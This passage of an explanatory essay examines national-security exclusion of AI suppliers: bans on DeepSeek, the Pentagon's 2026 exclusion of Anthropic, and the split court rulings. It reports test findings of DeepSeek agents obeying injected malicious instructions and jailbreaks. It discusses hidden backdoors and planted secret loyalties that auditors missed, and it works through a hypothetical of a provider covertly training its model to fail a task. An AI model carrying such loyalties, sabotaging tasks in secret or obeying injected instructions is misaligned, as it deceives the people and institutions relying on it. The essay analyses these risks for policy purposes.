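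In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky Lab, and Congress soon passed a government-wide ban. Officials pointed out that antivirus software has deep access to a computer and that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help spies. They did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done so, and the company denied it. Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument, ruling that the ban was meant to protect government computers, not to punish the company.

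Two other laws let officials exclude a supplier without a vote in Congress. Both require a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explain how the two laws differ.

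| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | Heads of federal agencies |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | The law itself requires none | Required in advance, except in urgent cases |

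### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Most official restrictions on Chinese AI concern data and foreign control. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because the company had not adequately explained how it handled personal data. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices the following month, citing the amount of data they collected and the risk that a foreign government could give the company orders that conflicted with Australian law. Taiwan and the Czech Republic also banned public bodies from using DeepSeek's products.

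Several US federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek from official devices. In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Texas extended its ban to Alibaba and other Chinese companies in January 2026.

Some evidence supports these concerns. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another company in Beijing without their consent. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

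These findings justify caution, but they do not show that DeepSeek hid malicious behaviour in its models. Poor defences may reflect less safety training, and the weaker code that CrowdStrike found in politically sensitive contexts also had an innocent explanation. A customer can avoid sending data to China by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but that would not remove a backdoor from the model's weights.

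### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used both exclusion laws against Anthropic, an American company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200m.

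Anthropic's terms for military users allowed work such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department.

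Two other events added to the Pentagon's distrust. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

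On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use another law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under Sections 3252 and 4713. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 decision in California and the Section 4713 decision in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review it.

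### Whether Anthropic could alter Claude

Michael's memorandum recommending the exclusion warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic answered that it had no access to its models once they were running on the Pentagon's systems, so it could not see the military's prompts, alter the models or shut them down. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and any new version is a separate model that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers can test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this account and eventually conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

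The government then relied more on the possibility that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" a model before delivering it. Anthropic's lack of access after delivery does not rule this out. The Pentagon tests models by comparing their answers to realistic prompts with those of people and other models. This helps but might not be enough, since Lamerton and Roger's black-box auditors missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served.

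Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that government lawyers made a similar point at a July hearing, calling AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware. That opacity is a good reason to worry about every supplier of large AI models. To justify excluding only Anthropic, the government also needed a reason to think Anthropic was more likely than the others to tamper.

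### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally. In her reading, Section 3252 covers covert acts or hacks by an adversary, and a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon needed at least an "articulable basis" to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model, and Lin found none.

The government's conduct weakened its case. The day after the formal exclusion, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" on a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. It had also begun auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious intrusions, but did not claim to have found any.

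Lin also found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them publicly, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. She stressed that the Pentagon was still free to buy its AI from somebody else.

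### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and dissent

The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Section 4713 exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The majority therefore did not need evidence of a hidden threat. The D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's own statement that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, on past refusals of government users' requests, and on the dispute over the operation abroad. One refusal affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin had given this incident little weight because Anthropic helped fix the problem and nothing suggested malice.

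The majority acknowledged Anthropic's claim that it had no remote "kill switch", but replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not keep using old ones forever. It added that the government was entitled to make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", in a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, means subverting a product deliberately and by deception, and does not include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

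The two courts were interpreting different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252. But they disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas and Rao thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. They also differed on fair process. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards.

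On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. The request was still pending in November, and the Section 4713 exclusion remained in force.

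### Whether exclusion rewards honesty

If a country excludes every Chinese model, an honest Chinese provider loses as much business there as a dishonest one, so the ban gives neither a reason to be honest. It can still prevent harm, because an excluded provider cannot use a backdoor against customers there.

Exclusion can even weaken deterrence elsewhere, because an excluded provider has less to lose. Half of Snoogle's original $400m penalty was lost business. If a general ban had already sent half of that business to rivals, the penalty would fall from $400m to $300m, and the expected penalty from $40m to $30m.

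The D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713 may also discourage providers from disclosing their objections. Suppose a provider with a $200m contract strongly objects to one military use. If it says so, it may be excluded and lose the whole contract. If it instead signs the Pentagon's terms but secretly trains its model to fail at that task, with a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected loss of business is only $20m. Criminal penalties for fraud would make deception less attractive, but a rule meant to protect the military from hidden restrictions should not make open restrictions much more costly than hidden ones.

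The Computer & Communications Industry Association supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers, because it treats openly stated licence terms as a security risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

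The government replies that national security cannot wait for proof. An army might first discover a hidden restriction when a system failed in battle. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion. It weighed military needs during a conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

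This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon stop using a model it distrusts, because even a small risk can justify switching if the possible harm is large enough. But it does not justify Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no law authorised that order. Anthropic said the measures as a whole could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted it with concerns. Losses on that scale would resemble a heavy penalty, though nobody had shown that Anthropic had hidden anything.

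A government could make exclusion reward honesty by letting suppliers submit evidence that is easier for honest ones to provide, such as training records and access for independent auditors. Suppose that, after reviewing this evidence, a customer would exclude 20% of honest suppliers and 70% of dishonest ones. If exclusion costs a supplier $200m, dishonesty adds (0.7 − 0.2) × $200m = $100m to its expected loss. Without the review, the customer might exclude 50% of both groups, in which case dishonesty would add nothing to the expected loss.

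### Models loyal to the government that tests them

The Pentagon has good reason to look for a model that serves a foreign state or the company that made it. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the executive branch has no such reason to look for models secretly loyal to itself. The foundation, a think tank that also supported Anthropic in court, says every American institution now positioned to evaluate frontier models for secret loyalties belongs to that branch.

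The executive branch also has much influence over AI companies. It buys their models, decides which products are secure enough for agencies to use, licenses exports of the chips they need, and enforces competition law against them. A company might therefore guess what officials want and train its models accordingly, without receiving an order. The foundation adds that giving evaluators the access they need to check a model's loyalties could also help officials influence its behaviour.

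Hegseth's threats against Anthropic show how officials can use this influence, although he was openly demanding a contract term, not a secret loyalty. The power to exclude suppliers would help officials who did want a secret loyalty. A company that refused could lose its government business, while one that complied would have little to fear from evaluators who answered to the same officials.

The foundation wants Congress to create an independent evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use and publish its results where possible. The foundation also encourages outside researchers to start testing commercial models now, because congressional offices mostly use the same models as the public.

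It suggests that AI companies might welcome this, because they could truthfully tell officials that nobody could insert a secret loyalty undetected. That is too optimistic, because auditors have missed many planted behaviours. The evaluator would also need protection from Congress itself, whose leaders may belong to the president's party or want models that favour them.
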